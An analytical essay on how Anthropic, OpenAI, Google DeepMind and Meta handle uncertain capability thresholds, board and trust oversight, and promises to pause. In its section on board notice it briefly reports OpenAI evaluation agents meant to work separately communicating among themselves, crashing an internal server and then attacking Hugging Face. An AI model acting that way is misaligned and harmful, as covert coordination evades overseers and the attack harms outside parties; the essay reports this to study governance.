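Anthropic first publicly applied its default to Claude Opus 4 and followed the rule closely. On May 22, 2025, the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards and said it had not determined that the model had definitely passed the threshold. The model's knowledge of dangerous weapons had improved so much that Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out the risk, which it had done for every earlier model.

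OpenAI gave much the same reason two months later for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It chose to activate the safeguards even though it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It did the same on February 5, 2026, for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. High cybersecurity capability means, roughly, that a model can automate either attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the search for useful vulnerabilities.

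OpenAI went from doubt to a firm conclusion about GPT-6 Astra in the 25 days between its announcements of August 7 and September 1, 2026, and paused some of its work on the model in the meantime. Anthropic, by contrast, still described the evidence on biological risk as ambiguous nine months after it released Opus 4.

Much of the difference is probably because cyberattacks can be tested more directly than biological weapons. The top cybersecurity tier in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers models that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems without human help. Testers can give a model real software on an isolated network and see whether its attacks work. They can't run an equivalent test for biology, because it would involve trying to build a biological weapon. A precautionary default may therefore have to last for years in biology,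 but only until testing is finished in cybersecurity.

### Doubtful models judged below the threshold

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 while version 2.2 and its default were still in force. A model crossed the relevant threshold if it could take over the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works entirely remotely. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that the model did not cross this threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult.

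Those two statements are hard to reconcile with the rule. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, and otherwise to act as if the model had crossed it. Anthropic presumably thought it had shown this, but its announcement addresses only the easier question of whether the model had crossed the threshold. Readers can't tell from it how much doubt would have led Anthropic to treat the model as having crossed.

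The practical difference may have been small. For a model past this threshold, version 2.2 required ASL-3 security and a written case explaining how Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic published a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 that addressed many of the same points, so it did much of what the default would have required without saying that the default applied. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the default.

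The decision on Claude Mythos 5 is more troubling. Anthropic wrote in the model's June 9, 2026 system card that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but still judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic had rewritten that threshold two weeks earlier, on May 26. Under version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make and deploy weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Under the new wording, a model must be able to replace scarce human expertise, so that a well-resourced team could use it to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model must therefore provide more help to meet the new threshold, but the weapons' consequences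 need only be comparable to those of COVID-19.

Anthropic's concession about Mythos 5 sounds very much like the help described in the old threshold. Whether the model would have met the whole threshold also depends on the scale of the weapons it could help with. Anthropic said it changed the wording to better track the threat it is worried about, which is plausible, because "significantly help" could describe a good search engine. Anthropic was also open about the change, which has its own section in its August *Risk Report* (2026). But changing a definition two weeks before a close decision will look convenient even if the new definition is better. Anthropic could have dispelled much of the suspicion by reporting its judgment under both wordings.

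The threshold for automated research has been even less stable. Anthropic clarified it in April 2026 and revised it in July, writing that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July revision, AI progress that is no faster than before does not count, even if it would have been much slower without AI tools, because the threshold is meant to detect progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating.

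Better measurement did not remove the doubt either. In *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, the broadcaster CNA reported on an 11-week assessment by METR that drew on confidential research, interviews and data from unreleased models. METR found that the benchmark performance of Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi gives METR's uncertainty interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold, a doubling, is well inside that interval.

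On these figures, whether the threshold counts as crossed depends on the burden of proof. Nobody could show whether the pace was above or below double, so a default like the one in version 2.2 would have treated the threshold as crossed, while a rule requiring proof of danger would have treated it as not crossed. The requirement that AI be a substantial cause is easier to satisfy, because under the definition this only has to be plausible, and METR's 80 percent is more than enough for that.

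People who had seen the same report disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thought it looked already crossed, while METR called this only plausible in its own review. According to Zinner, Anthropic described its verdict on Mythos 5.2 as uncertain. Because the definition covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed, the company could declare the threshold met the next day without settling whether the progress observed so far was enough.

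### Does caution depend on whether the safeguards are ready?

Developers may be cautious when the safeguards already exist and give themselves the benefit of the doubt when they don't. Anthropic's history offers some support for this. Anthropic says it could put ASL-3 in place at a reasonable cost to the company. On May 14, 2025, eight days before activating the safeguards, it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the model's refusals than from theft by an employee. The argument is reasonable, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it.

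Anthropic's replacement of the default in 2026 fits the suspicion even better. Anthropic wrote that the protections it had outlined for higher levels might prove "outright impossible to implement without collective action". It gave the example of security against the most capable state attackers, which is "currently not possible" according to a RAND report. Anthropic was open about choosing to restructure its policy before it reached those levels, but the change removed its duty to act on doubt just when doing so might have become very burdensome.

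Once a company has built its safeguards, extending them to one more model might cost $5 million instead of $50 million, which lowers the break-even probability from 2.5 percent to 0.25 percent. Even a conscientious company would therefore be cautious more often when its safeguards were ready. The company makes a mistake only if the cost influences its estimate of the probability that a model has reached the threshold, for example if its experts become more confident that the model is below it because the safeguards would delay the launch. Outsiders could look for this if developers published the probabilities behind their decisions, but Anthropic and OpenAI generally give only a conclusion and a reason.

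A rule that requires safeguards when test results are ambiguous can also lead a company to build them in advance, because it knows it may need them. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop more accurate filters for dangerous biological content in order to comply with the ASL-3 standard.

Astra is the clearest case against the suspicion. OpenAI admitted that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its highest threshold when some of its internal work did not meet the stronger controls it wanted, and the admission delayed it. OpenAI was under more pressure than usual to be careful, though, because its models had attacked Hugging Face only a few weeks earlier. Opus 4.6 doesn't fit the suspicion neatly either. Anthropic already had ASL-3 safeguards, so treating the model as past the threshold would have added little burden at first, but it would also have obliged Anthropic to show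 that the model did not need ASL-4 safeguards.

Seven decisions by two companies aren't enough to establish what motivates the companies. The suspicion seems more justified about changes to the rules than about decisions made under them.

### Does caution blur what a threshold means?

If a company gives the same label to models that have crossed a threshold and models that only might have, the label becomes less informative. A government told that a model is "High" in biology doesn't learn whether the model can help a novice make a weapon. In the made-up example, 71 of every 100 models with a high score would be below the threshold. After several such warnings, officials might stop paying attention.

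Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would be the moment to persuade other companies and governments to act together. Instead, it could report only that it had added safeguards because it wasn't sure whether a model had crossed one, and it found that this uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action by others.

This seems to be a problem with how companies report their decisions rather than with precaution. A company can state separately how it is treating a model and what it believes the model can do. OpenAI did this for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, writing that it was applying the safeguards without definitive evidence that the models had reached the threshold. Its two announcements about Astra also distinguished doubt from confirmation, so readers could see that the evidence had become stronger. Removing the default would not have given Anthropic a better case to present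 to governments, because the evidence would have been just as weak.

A harder problem is that uncertainty about a model can carry over from one level to the next. Under version 2.2, a model that Anthropic couldn't show to be below one threshold received the ASL-3 safeguards, and Anthropic then had to show that it was below the next threshold. This may be difficult once the model passes nearly every test that the company can run quickly. Without a test that the model can still fail, the precautionary default could move it up to ASL-4, even though no one had evidence that it belonged there and Anthropic had not yet worked out what ASL-4 involved.

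Version 3.0 avoids this climb by focusing on how large the risk is after safeguards, but it gives up the automatic consequence that made the old rule useful. Google's tracked level for stealth suggests a compromise. Doubt is enough to place a model at that level, but the resulting duties are comparatively light, including a periodic assessment of the risk from misalignment. A company could impose modest duties when it is in doubt and keep the most demanding ones for when it has good evidence that a model has crossed a threshold.

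## Informing executives, boards and Anthropic's trust

When specialists can't determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, executives usually decide how to treat it. Directors and trustees can correct a bad decision only if they hear about it, and developers differ a lot in what they promise to tell them.

### How a question moves up at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) works mainly from two documents. The Capabilities Report contains the results of the automated tests. In the Safeguards Report, staff list the ways a planned deployment could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. This report should also mention any notable limitations of this information.

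The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or, if it finds the safeguards insufficient, propose stronger ones or a more restricted release. OpenAI expects the group to look for measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The recommendation goes to the chief executive or a designated deputy, who can accept or reject it.

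OpenAI's leadership also appoints the SAG's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. Short terms bring in fresh views, but they also let leadership remove a member who often recommends delay by simply not reappointing them.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees these decisions. It can review them and require reports from the leadership, but OpenAI does not promise to send it the Capabilities Report, the Safeguards Report or the SAG's recommendation. The leadership also does not have to tell the committee when it overrules the SAG, which is probably when a director would most want to know. OpenAI does keep a record of the SAG's reasoning, so the committee should be able to find out if it asks. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, but unlike the committee, they cannot insist on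 an answer.

OpenAI's account from November 2026 is no firmer, since the "may" that makes the SAG's review optional apparently also covers oversight by the SSC.

### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

Under the Preparedness Framework, only the full board, not the SSC, can reverse a decision of the leadership. OpenAI (2025) described the committee's powers more broadly in an update for the Paris AI summit, writing that the SSC "has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved".

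The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of the restructuring, these let the committee require measures to reduce risk, including halting a release. The corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. The committee is part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which oversees the corporation.

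Not For Private Gain calls the SSC's power an effective approval right, which may be too strong. An approval right would require OpenAI to wait for the committee's answer before a release, whereas a power only to halt releases would let OpenAI go ahead until the committee objects. OpenAI hasn't published the contractual language that would show which power the SSC has, or explained which decisions count as matters of "safety and security".

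The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had formally requested a delay twice. He said that on many other occasions it had asked for more data before its "final review", which also delayed the model. His testimony suggests that the SSC sees at least some models before their release, even though the Preparedness Framework doesn't guarantee it. OpenAI plans to rewrite the framework, much of which dates back to 2023 according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The rewrite would be a good opportunity to make that practice a rule.

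OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework makes one subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo, responsible for complying with California's law and another, OpenAI Ireland, responsible for complying with the European code. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk "for EU purposes". OpenAI will present material changes in the framework, such as a redefined risk tier, to both the SSC and the Irish board. It makes no similar promise about the evidence on a particular model, so the Irish directors might not learn that a model had reached a risk tier.

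The fast-track procedure doesn't require anyone to contact the SSC, so urgent cases don't have to reach directors any faster. OpenAI has a separate plan for AI safety incidents, under which staff judge how severe an incident is and notify "appropriate internal teams". Even if everyone followed these procedures, an urgent question could reach the chief executive within an hour and the directors a month later.

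### How Anthropic informs its board and trust

At Anthropic, most of the duties to inform directors and trustees depend on the Risk Reports. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, staff experts draft each report, and other employees check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then receive the report and the feedback, and decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. The policy has no rule for disagreements between them.

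After approving a report, the two executives "promptly" share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), along with their decision and the internal feedback. Anthropic's notes on its revisions through May 2026 list no changes to this procedure other than new rights for the LTBT.

Sending the feedback is a good rule. If an internal reviewer thought the case for low risk was weak, a director can ask the executives why they went ahead anyway. But the director would be asking them to change a decision they had already made.

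The board and the LTBT must approve a Risk Report, rather than just receive it, if marginal risk analysis plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that a company's models add relatively little danger because other developers' models pose risks anyway. The "major role" requirement is a higher bar than GovAI's description, in which a decision based partly on such an argument triggers approval. If Anthropic relies partly on the argument while it considers industry-wide risk high, it only has to add material to the report, including a comparison with competitors, an explanation of how that comparison affected the decision, and an account of what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

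Anthropic doesn't define "major" or say who decides whether the bar has been met. A sensible test would be whether the executives would have made the same decision without the comparison. If they think a model's safeguards are good enough and merely add that a rival's are worse, the comparison doesn't affect the decision. If they released the model only because a rival had released one, they would need the approval of both bodies. The executives would presumably apply this test themselves, which is a weakness because they would be judging whether their own decision needs approval.

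OpenAI can also relax its safeguards in response to a competitor's release. It promises to acknowledge this publicly but does not require the board's approval.

### The trust's rights since April 2026

The April 2026 revision gave the LTBT the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report, in addition to the briefings and the power to approve outside reviewers. The powers to request a review and to approve the reviewer are more valuable together, because trustees who could request a review but not reject a reviewer might get one who was eager to please the company. Before April, Anthropic only had to consult the board and the LTBT about the choice of reviewer.

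The LTBT can also influence whether a review is compulsory. Under version 3.0, a report counts as significantly redacted if the trustees think it is, even if the executives and the board disagree. But the trustees cannot decide on their own that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research, which is the other condition for a compulsory review.

Outside reviewers see almost everything, since Anthropic may withhold only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. But their comments are likely to come late. Under version 3.0, Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the LTBT, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving it. Directors and trustees might therefore have the report for 37 days before they get an independent opinion on a decision executives have already made. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews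 finished before the board and the LTBT consider a report, and that it may require this later.

Models released between Risk Reports leave a larger gap. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves their deployment, but version 3.0 has no separate step for informing the directors. Directors can read the public system card. The LTBT's briefings may also cover such releases, depending on how often they take place. Anthropic promises "regular" briefings in its notes but doesn't give an interval.

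Reports of possible violations reach the board more dependably. Staff can submit them anonymously, and the board receives an update on them every quarter, whether or not Anthropic found that they had merit. If Anthropic confirms a violation that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it.

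Anthropic's board also has more control over changes to the rules than OpenAI's does. It approves changes to Anthropic's policy after consulting the LTBT. At OpenAI, the SAG reviews changes to the Preparedness Framework and the leadership decides.

### Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind at least requires an internal review of safeguards before the external release of a model at the critical level for cyberattacks. But its rules for these reviews don't require it to bring the matter to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet's directors may well hear of serious cases through ordinary corporate reporting, but outsiders can't rely on that.

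METR's count of accountability arrangements doesn't show whether a director at Meta, xAI, Microsoft or Amazon would hear of a worrying test result before a launch, or at all, so the following table leaves these companies out.

| Company and trigger | Recipient | Before or after the decision | Inform or approve | Deadline | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: planned deployment | SAG | Before | SAG recommends | None | Capabilities Report and, where needed, Safeguards Report |
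| OpenAI: recommendation from the SAG | Chief executive or deputy | Makes the decision | Approves or rejects | None | Recommendation, reasons and risks |
| OpenAI: rapidly developing risk | SAG and leadership | Before, if time allows | Inform | "Urgently" | The report on the risk |
| OpenAI: no fixed trigger | SSC | Either | Inform, with power to halt a release | None | Whatever the SSC asks for |
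| Anthropic: completed Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Make the decision | Approve | Every three to six months | Risk Report and feedback |
| Anthropic: approved Risk Report | Board and LTBT | After | Inform | "Promptly" | Decision, Risk Report and internal feedback |
| Anthropic: marginal risk plays a major role | Board and LTBT | Before | Approve | None | Risk Report with comparison to competitors |
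| Anthropic: regular briefings | LTBT | Either | Inform | "Regular" | A briefing |
| Anthropic: choice of outside reviewer | LTBT | Before | Approve | None | The proposed reviewer |
| Anthropic: reports of violations | Board | After | Inform | Quarterly, or "promptly" if confirmed and serious | Updates on the reports |
| Google DeepMind: critical level for cyberattacks | Internal review council | Before external release | Council reviews | None | Safety case |

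### One unclear result at three companies

Suppose a new model breaks into most of the practice networks in a cybersecurity test two weeks before its planned release. The experts disagree about whether it could do the same to well-defended targets in the real world. OpenAI was in a similar position in August 2026, when its assessment of Astra was still preliminary, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

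At OpenAI, the result would reach the SAG through the ordinary process, in the Capabilities Report. The SAG could treat the model as past the threshold or ask for a closer study, perhaps with outside experts. If the study took longer than two weeks, the leadership would have to either postpone the launch or decide without the SAG's conclusion. The SSC could demand the evidence and halt the release at any time, but nobody would be obliged to tell it that there was a question. Judging by Kolter's testimony, the committee would probably hear of a major model before launch, but it might not hear that the experts disagreed.

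Anthropic's policy might not cover the result. Version 3.0 has thresholds for two kinds of chemical and biological weapons work, for sabotage by AI systems and for automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic's notes on the revisions through May 2026 don't mention adding one. Anthropic would have to examine the result in a Risk Report if it bore on an existing threshold, for example because a model that is good at hacking could also sabotage the company's own systems. It could also choose to treat cyberattacks as a separate catastrophic risk.

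Even then, the board and the LTBT would receive the Risk Report only after the executives had approved it. If the last report had just come out, the next could be six months away, and the model would have been on sale for most of that time. The trustees might learn of the result sooner at a briefing. The executives would need prior approval only if they justified the release largely by pointing to competitors.

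At Google DeepMind, a result like this would probably reach the alert threshold for cyberattacks and lead to closer study. If staff concluded that the model had reached the critical level, the safeguards would have to be reviewed before the external release. If they couldn't decide, they would have no general rule for how to treat the model, and no step in these reviews would bring the disagreement to Alphabet's board.

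At all three companies, the executives could release the model before any director heard that the experts disagreed. They would probably tell the directors about a serious disagreement, but the published rules leave that decision to the executives.

### What makes notice useful

Notice is most useful before a release, when delay is still relatively easy. Regular board meetings don't ensure that directors hear of a problem by then. Suppose a committee meets every 91 days and a problem appears 14 days before a launch. If meetings are scheduled independently of the launch, the chance that one falls in between is 14 ÷ 91, or about 15 percent. With a meeting every 30 days, it is only 47 percent. A company that wants its directors to have a say has to contact them when the problem appears.

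Receiving documents earlier would also help the SSC. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI is still working on a framework for this. If the SSC received the documentation, it could object while a model was still in training, instead of a few days before launch.

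A right to request information does little to help directors who don't know that anything is wrong. The weeks before the attack on Hugging Face are an example. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff noticed in May 2026 that agents meant to work separately were communicating. On June 27, responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI resumed the evaluations on July 7, and the attack followed within a week. California's attorney general has since alleged that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

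Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier failures. The committee had the power to demand a report on them at any point, and perhaps to stop the evaluations. But it could hardly have used that power if the only people who knew about the failures thought them too minor to report.

The directors also need evidence unfiltered by the executives. If nine experts examined the model in the example and four thought it had crossed the threshold, an executive could truthfully tell the board that most experts thought it had not. A director who saw the individual opinions would be more likely to ask what worried the other four. Even an honest executive might leave this out, because people who have already decided to go ahead tend to find the reasons for doing so more convincing. Anthropic's rule on internal feedback helps protect against this, and OpenAI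 has no equivalent for the SSC.

The SSC directors who have to read this material are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. Directors who sit on both boards are also supposed to check decisions made by a company they help run. In September 2026, Kolter was still the only nonprofit director who did not sit on the company's board, although the restructuring agreements required a second by late October.

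### The case for leaving the details to management

Developers have good reasons not to write a long list of duties to inform the board. Directors meet only occasionally, and few could interpret the results of a hacking test without help. If OpenAI sent them every Capabilities Report, most of the reports would describe models that raised no concern, and the directors might start to skim. Reports on cybersecurity can also describe unpatched flaws in other companies' software, so each additional reader adds some risk of a leak.

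OpenAI's rule that the SAG cannot hold up the leadership lets the chief executive suspend work on a dangerous model without waiting for the safety experts, though it also appears to let the leadership bypass them. Requiring board approval first would slow down precautions as well as launches. It could also blur responsibility, because executives might propose riskier plans expecting the board to catch any mistake, while directors might approve them assuming the executives knew best.

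These are strong arguments for letting management make the decisions, but they give little reason not to tell the directors about the difficult ones. A company could promise to send its board the same report that the executives receive, before releasing a model, whenever its specialists can't rule out that the model has reached a threshold or the executives overrule them. It could remove the details of any unpatched flaws, and the executives would still be free to act at once. The directors would have little extra to read. Between July 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI publicly said that it could not rule out a threshold for three models, so on that record the rule would have added about three reports in just over a year.

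## What happens when safeguards are not ready

A model may cross a threshold before its safeguards are finished or can be shown to work. The executives then have to decide whether to use temporary protections, hold the model back, or stop work on it.

### The possible responses

The mildest response is to use interim measures, which are temporary substitutes for the required safeguards. A company can also restrict access, for example to a few vetted security firms, or delay the release for everyone. If customers already use the model, the company may have to withdraw it. Halting training is usually more disruptive, because it delays later models too. The last resort is to delete the model's weights to prevent theft, though this doesn't affect copies that have already been stolen.

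The table shows which of these responses four companies have promised, and when.

| Response | Company | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures | Anthropic, version 2.2 | A model needs ASL-3 safeguards that are not ready |
| Restricted access | Meta | A model reaches Meta's "high" or "critical" level |
| Delayed release | OpenAI | A model has High capability and lacks sufficient safeguards |
| Delayed release | Google DeepMind | A model at a critical level has not passed its safety review |
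| Withdrawal | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Interim measures cannot make use of the model safe enough |
| Halt to training | Anthropic, version 2.2 | A model in training matches one that needs ASL-3 security, and that security is not ready |
| Halt to training | Anthropic, version 3.0 | A "highly capable" model lacks a strong safety argument, under certain conditions about competitors |
| Halt to training | OpenAI | A model has Critical capability and lacks sufficient safeguards |
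| Halt to training | Meta | A model reaches the "critical" level and Meta cannot reduce the risk |
| Deletion of weights | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Interim measures cannot protect the weights |

Anthropic replaced version 2.2 in February 2026, and version 3.0 contains no promise to withdraw a model or delete its weights.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

METR found conditions for halting both development and deployment in all three of the early frameworks it examined. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's framework had the simplest rule, which required the company to pause whenever it reached a new level of capability without the matching protections. This rule does not distinguish between a company that has nearly finished a filter and one that has not started.

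By version 2.2, Anthropic had added options between continuing as normal and stopping. If a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance but were faster or simpler to build. Anthropic might block some of the model's answers, make its automated monitoring more sensitive, or pass questions in a dangerous field to a weaker model. It might also protect the weights by moving them to an isolated network. The two executives had to share their plan with the board and the LTBT.

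A quick measure can be as safe as the full standard, and the two differ mostly in how they affect users. For example, a company that sends every biology question to an older model probably stops as many would-be attackers as a good filter does, but it also gives every biologist worse answers. Anthropic promised to choose, among the measures that were safe enough, those that changed the customer's experience least.

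If interim measures failed, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It expected to need these steps only rarely.

Anthropic's promise to pause training depended only on security, which made it narrower than many people assumed. Anthropic could keep training a stronger model while its filters against misuse were unfinished, as long as it could protect the weights from theft. Anthropic presumably reasoned that customers can't misuse a model they can't access. That reasoning works for biological weapons, but it is less convincing for models that might attack someone during training or testing, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

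Early versions of Anthropic's policy also had exceptions. Version 1.0 allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe. A footnote in version 2.2 went further with a marginal-risk clause. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because its models would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

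### Delay that depends on competitors

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework moved the provision about competitors from a footnote into the main rule. Anthropic now promises to delay its work only when a "highly capable" model is involved, which in that version meant one that could double the pace of AI progress. Even then, an appendix makes the duty depend on what other companies are doing.

If Anthropic is in the lead and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it is required to have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes its lead is significant. For example, if it were four months ahead and needed six months to finish its safeguards, it might stop for three months and then continue without them.

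Anthropic must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong safety argument. It must then match or exceed their overall protection before it continues. If a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay.

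Anthropic has no duty to delay when rivals are close behind and their safeguards are weak or unknown, although it considers that situation likely enough to prepare for. It may also continue when it is unsure about its competitors, because each duty to delay begins only when it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about them. Version 2.2, by contrast, called for more protection when a model's capabilities were in doubt. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

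The gap became important in November 2026, when Anthropic declared it had met its threshold for automated research. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. A clear lead is therefore hard to show. Showing that every competitor is safe may be even harder, because OpenAI says it doesn't know whether other companies follow comparable standards.

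Version 3.1 of Anthropic's safety framework, from April 2026, clarified that the company remains free to pause. This helps anyone who read version 3.0 as a decision never to pause alone, but it adds no commitment, because any company is free to pause.

### The collective-action argument and the charge of a broken promise

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the public has an interest in the total risk from all developers, which one company's pause may not reduce. It says that if careful developers stop while others go on, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research on the strongest models and to influence the industry.

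A hypothetical example shows when this argument works. Suppose a careful company's model adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and two careless rivals' models add 4 points each, for a total of about 9. If the careful company pauses, it removes its 1 point. But if its rivals take more risks without its research and example, and their models add 5 points each, the total rises to 10. In this example, the pause increases the total risk if it adds more than half a point to each rival's risk.

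Anthropic can also point out that it changed the rule publicly, before the rule required it to act. If the company already expected to abandon an unconditional promise in a crisis, keeping that promise in writing would have misled people.

The critics' best reply is that a promise to pause only has value when pausing is hard to do. Version 2.2 describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. It was as obvious in 2023 as in 2026 that competition might make such a promise hard to keep. Meanwhile, the company benefited from its reputation. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. On this view, Anthropic took credit for the promise and withdrew it before having to act on it.

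In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* had already reported that the company released its first ASL-3 model without keeping a 2023 commitment to define ASL-4 by then. Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original commitment also covered detailed tests for warning signs, which the current policy lacked.

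Another weakness of the collective-action argument is that every developer can use it. In the example, the risk from these models would be zero if all three companies paused, but each can reason that its own pause would achieve little. If they all reason this way, the total stays at 9. Rivals might be more willing to pause if they could count on at least one company to pause.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much influence a company loses by pausing. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread because other companies copy them, and he concedes that it still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi uses this concession to argue that if Anthropic could raise standards from second place, it has less excuse for racing, which also drives others towards superintelligence,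 particularly as he finds its standards woefully inadequate.

Anthropic seems right that an unlimited pause by one company could do more harm than good, but that is a reason to limit the promise, not to make all of it depend on competitors. The company could have kept an unconditional promise to stop for, say, six weeks while it worked on missing safeguards and asked others to join it. In November 2026 it chose to announce a delay of at least that length, so a short pause was evidently feasible. It is fair to call this a "broken promise" given what people had been led to expect, though Anthropic replaced the promise before any known case in which it would have had to pause.

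### OpenAI's rules for High and Critical

Since 2023, OpenAI has set different risk thresholds for deployment and training. Under its first framework, it would not deploy a model whose risk after safeguards was above "medium", and would not develop one further if that risk was above "high". thezvi welcomed the separate threshold for training in a review of the framework, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*.

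The 2025 version keeps the separation but applies it to capabilities. Insufficient safeguards block deployment at High and further development at Critical. OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would be sufficient at Critical, so it promised to halt further development of any model at that level until it had.

On paper, OpenAI's halt rule is firmer than Anthropic's current rule because it doesn't depend on who is in the lead. But OpenAI's leadership decides which safeguards are sufficient, and under the framework's marginal-risk clause, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and remain more protective than the other developer.

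The clause has a sensible purpose. If anyone can already download an unguarded model that explains how to make a weapon, refusing to release a guarded one protects few people and may push customers towards the unguarded one. The requirement to stay ahead of the rival is meant to stop developers from repeatedly weakening their safeguards to match one another.

A clause that lets a developer weaken its safeguards when a rival's are weaker, provided it stays more protective than the rival, may only slow a race to weaker safeguards. Suppose OpenAI requires its filters to stop 99 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's filters stop 50 percent. OpenAI could lower its requirement to 60 percent and still be more protective. A third company with a similar clause could then point to both of them and choose 55 percent. Each could honestly say that it had added little to the risk, because each would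 measure its contribution from a baseline that others had already lowered. A fixed minimum that applied whatever competitors did would prevent this.

Whether a developer has met its safeguard requirements can depend on how its framework defines them. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the protections against misalignment that its framework required for a model it was treating as High in cybersecurity, and that this also violated California's law. OpenAI denied it. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those protections only for models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without human help. It added that its tests and its experts, including the SAG, had found no such autonomy in the model.

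OpenAI's reading makes sense as policy, because a model that can't act alone for long has fewer chances to do harm on its own. It is weaker as an answer to the complaint, because a condition that decides whether a safeguard is compulsory belongs in the framework's text, and here OpenAI supplied the condition itself and stood to gain from it. OpenAI also seems to have treated the two capabilities differently. It assumed that the model was High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule this out, but it relied on indirect tests to conclude that the model lacked autonomy.

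### Google DeepMind and Meta

Under Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, the company would pause deployment or development, or add other procedures such as more precise tests, if a model reached an alert threshold before safeguards were ready. The current reviews come before external release or high-risk internal use, so failing a review would delay those steps, but Google could apparently keep training the model.

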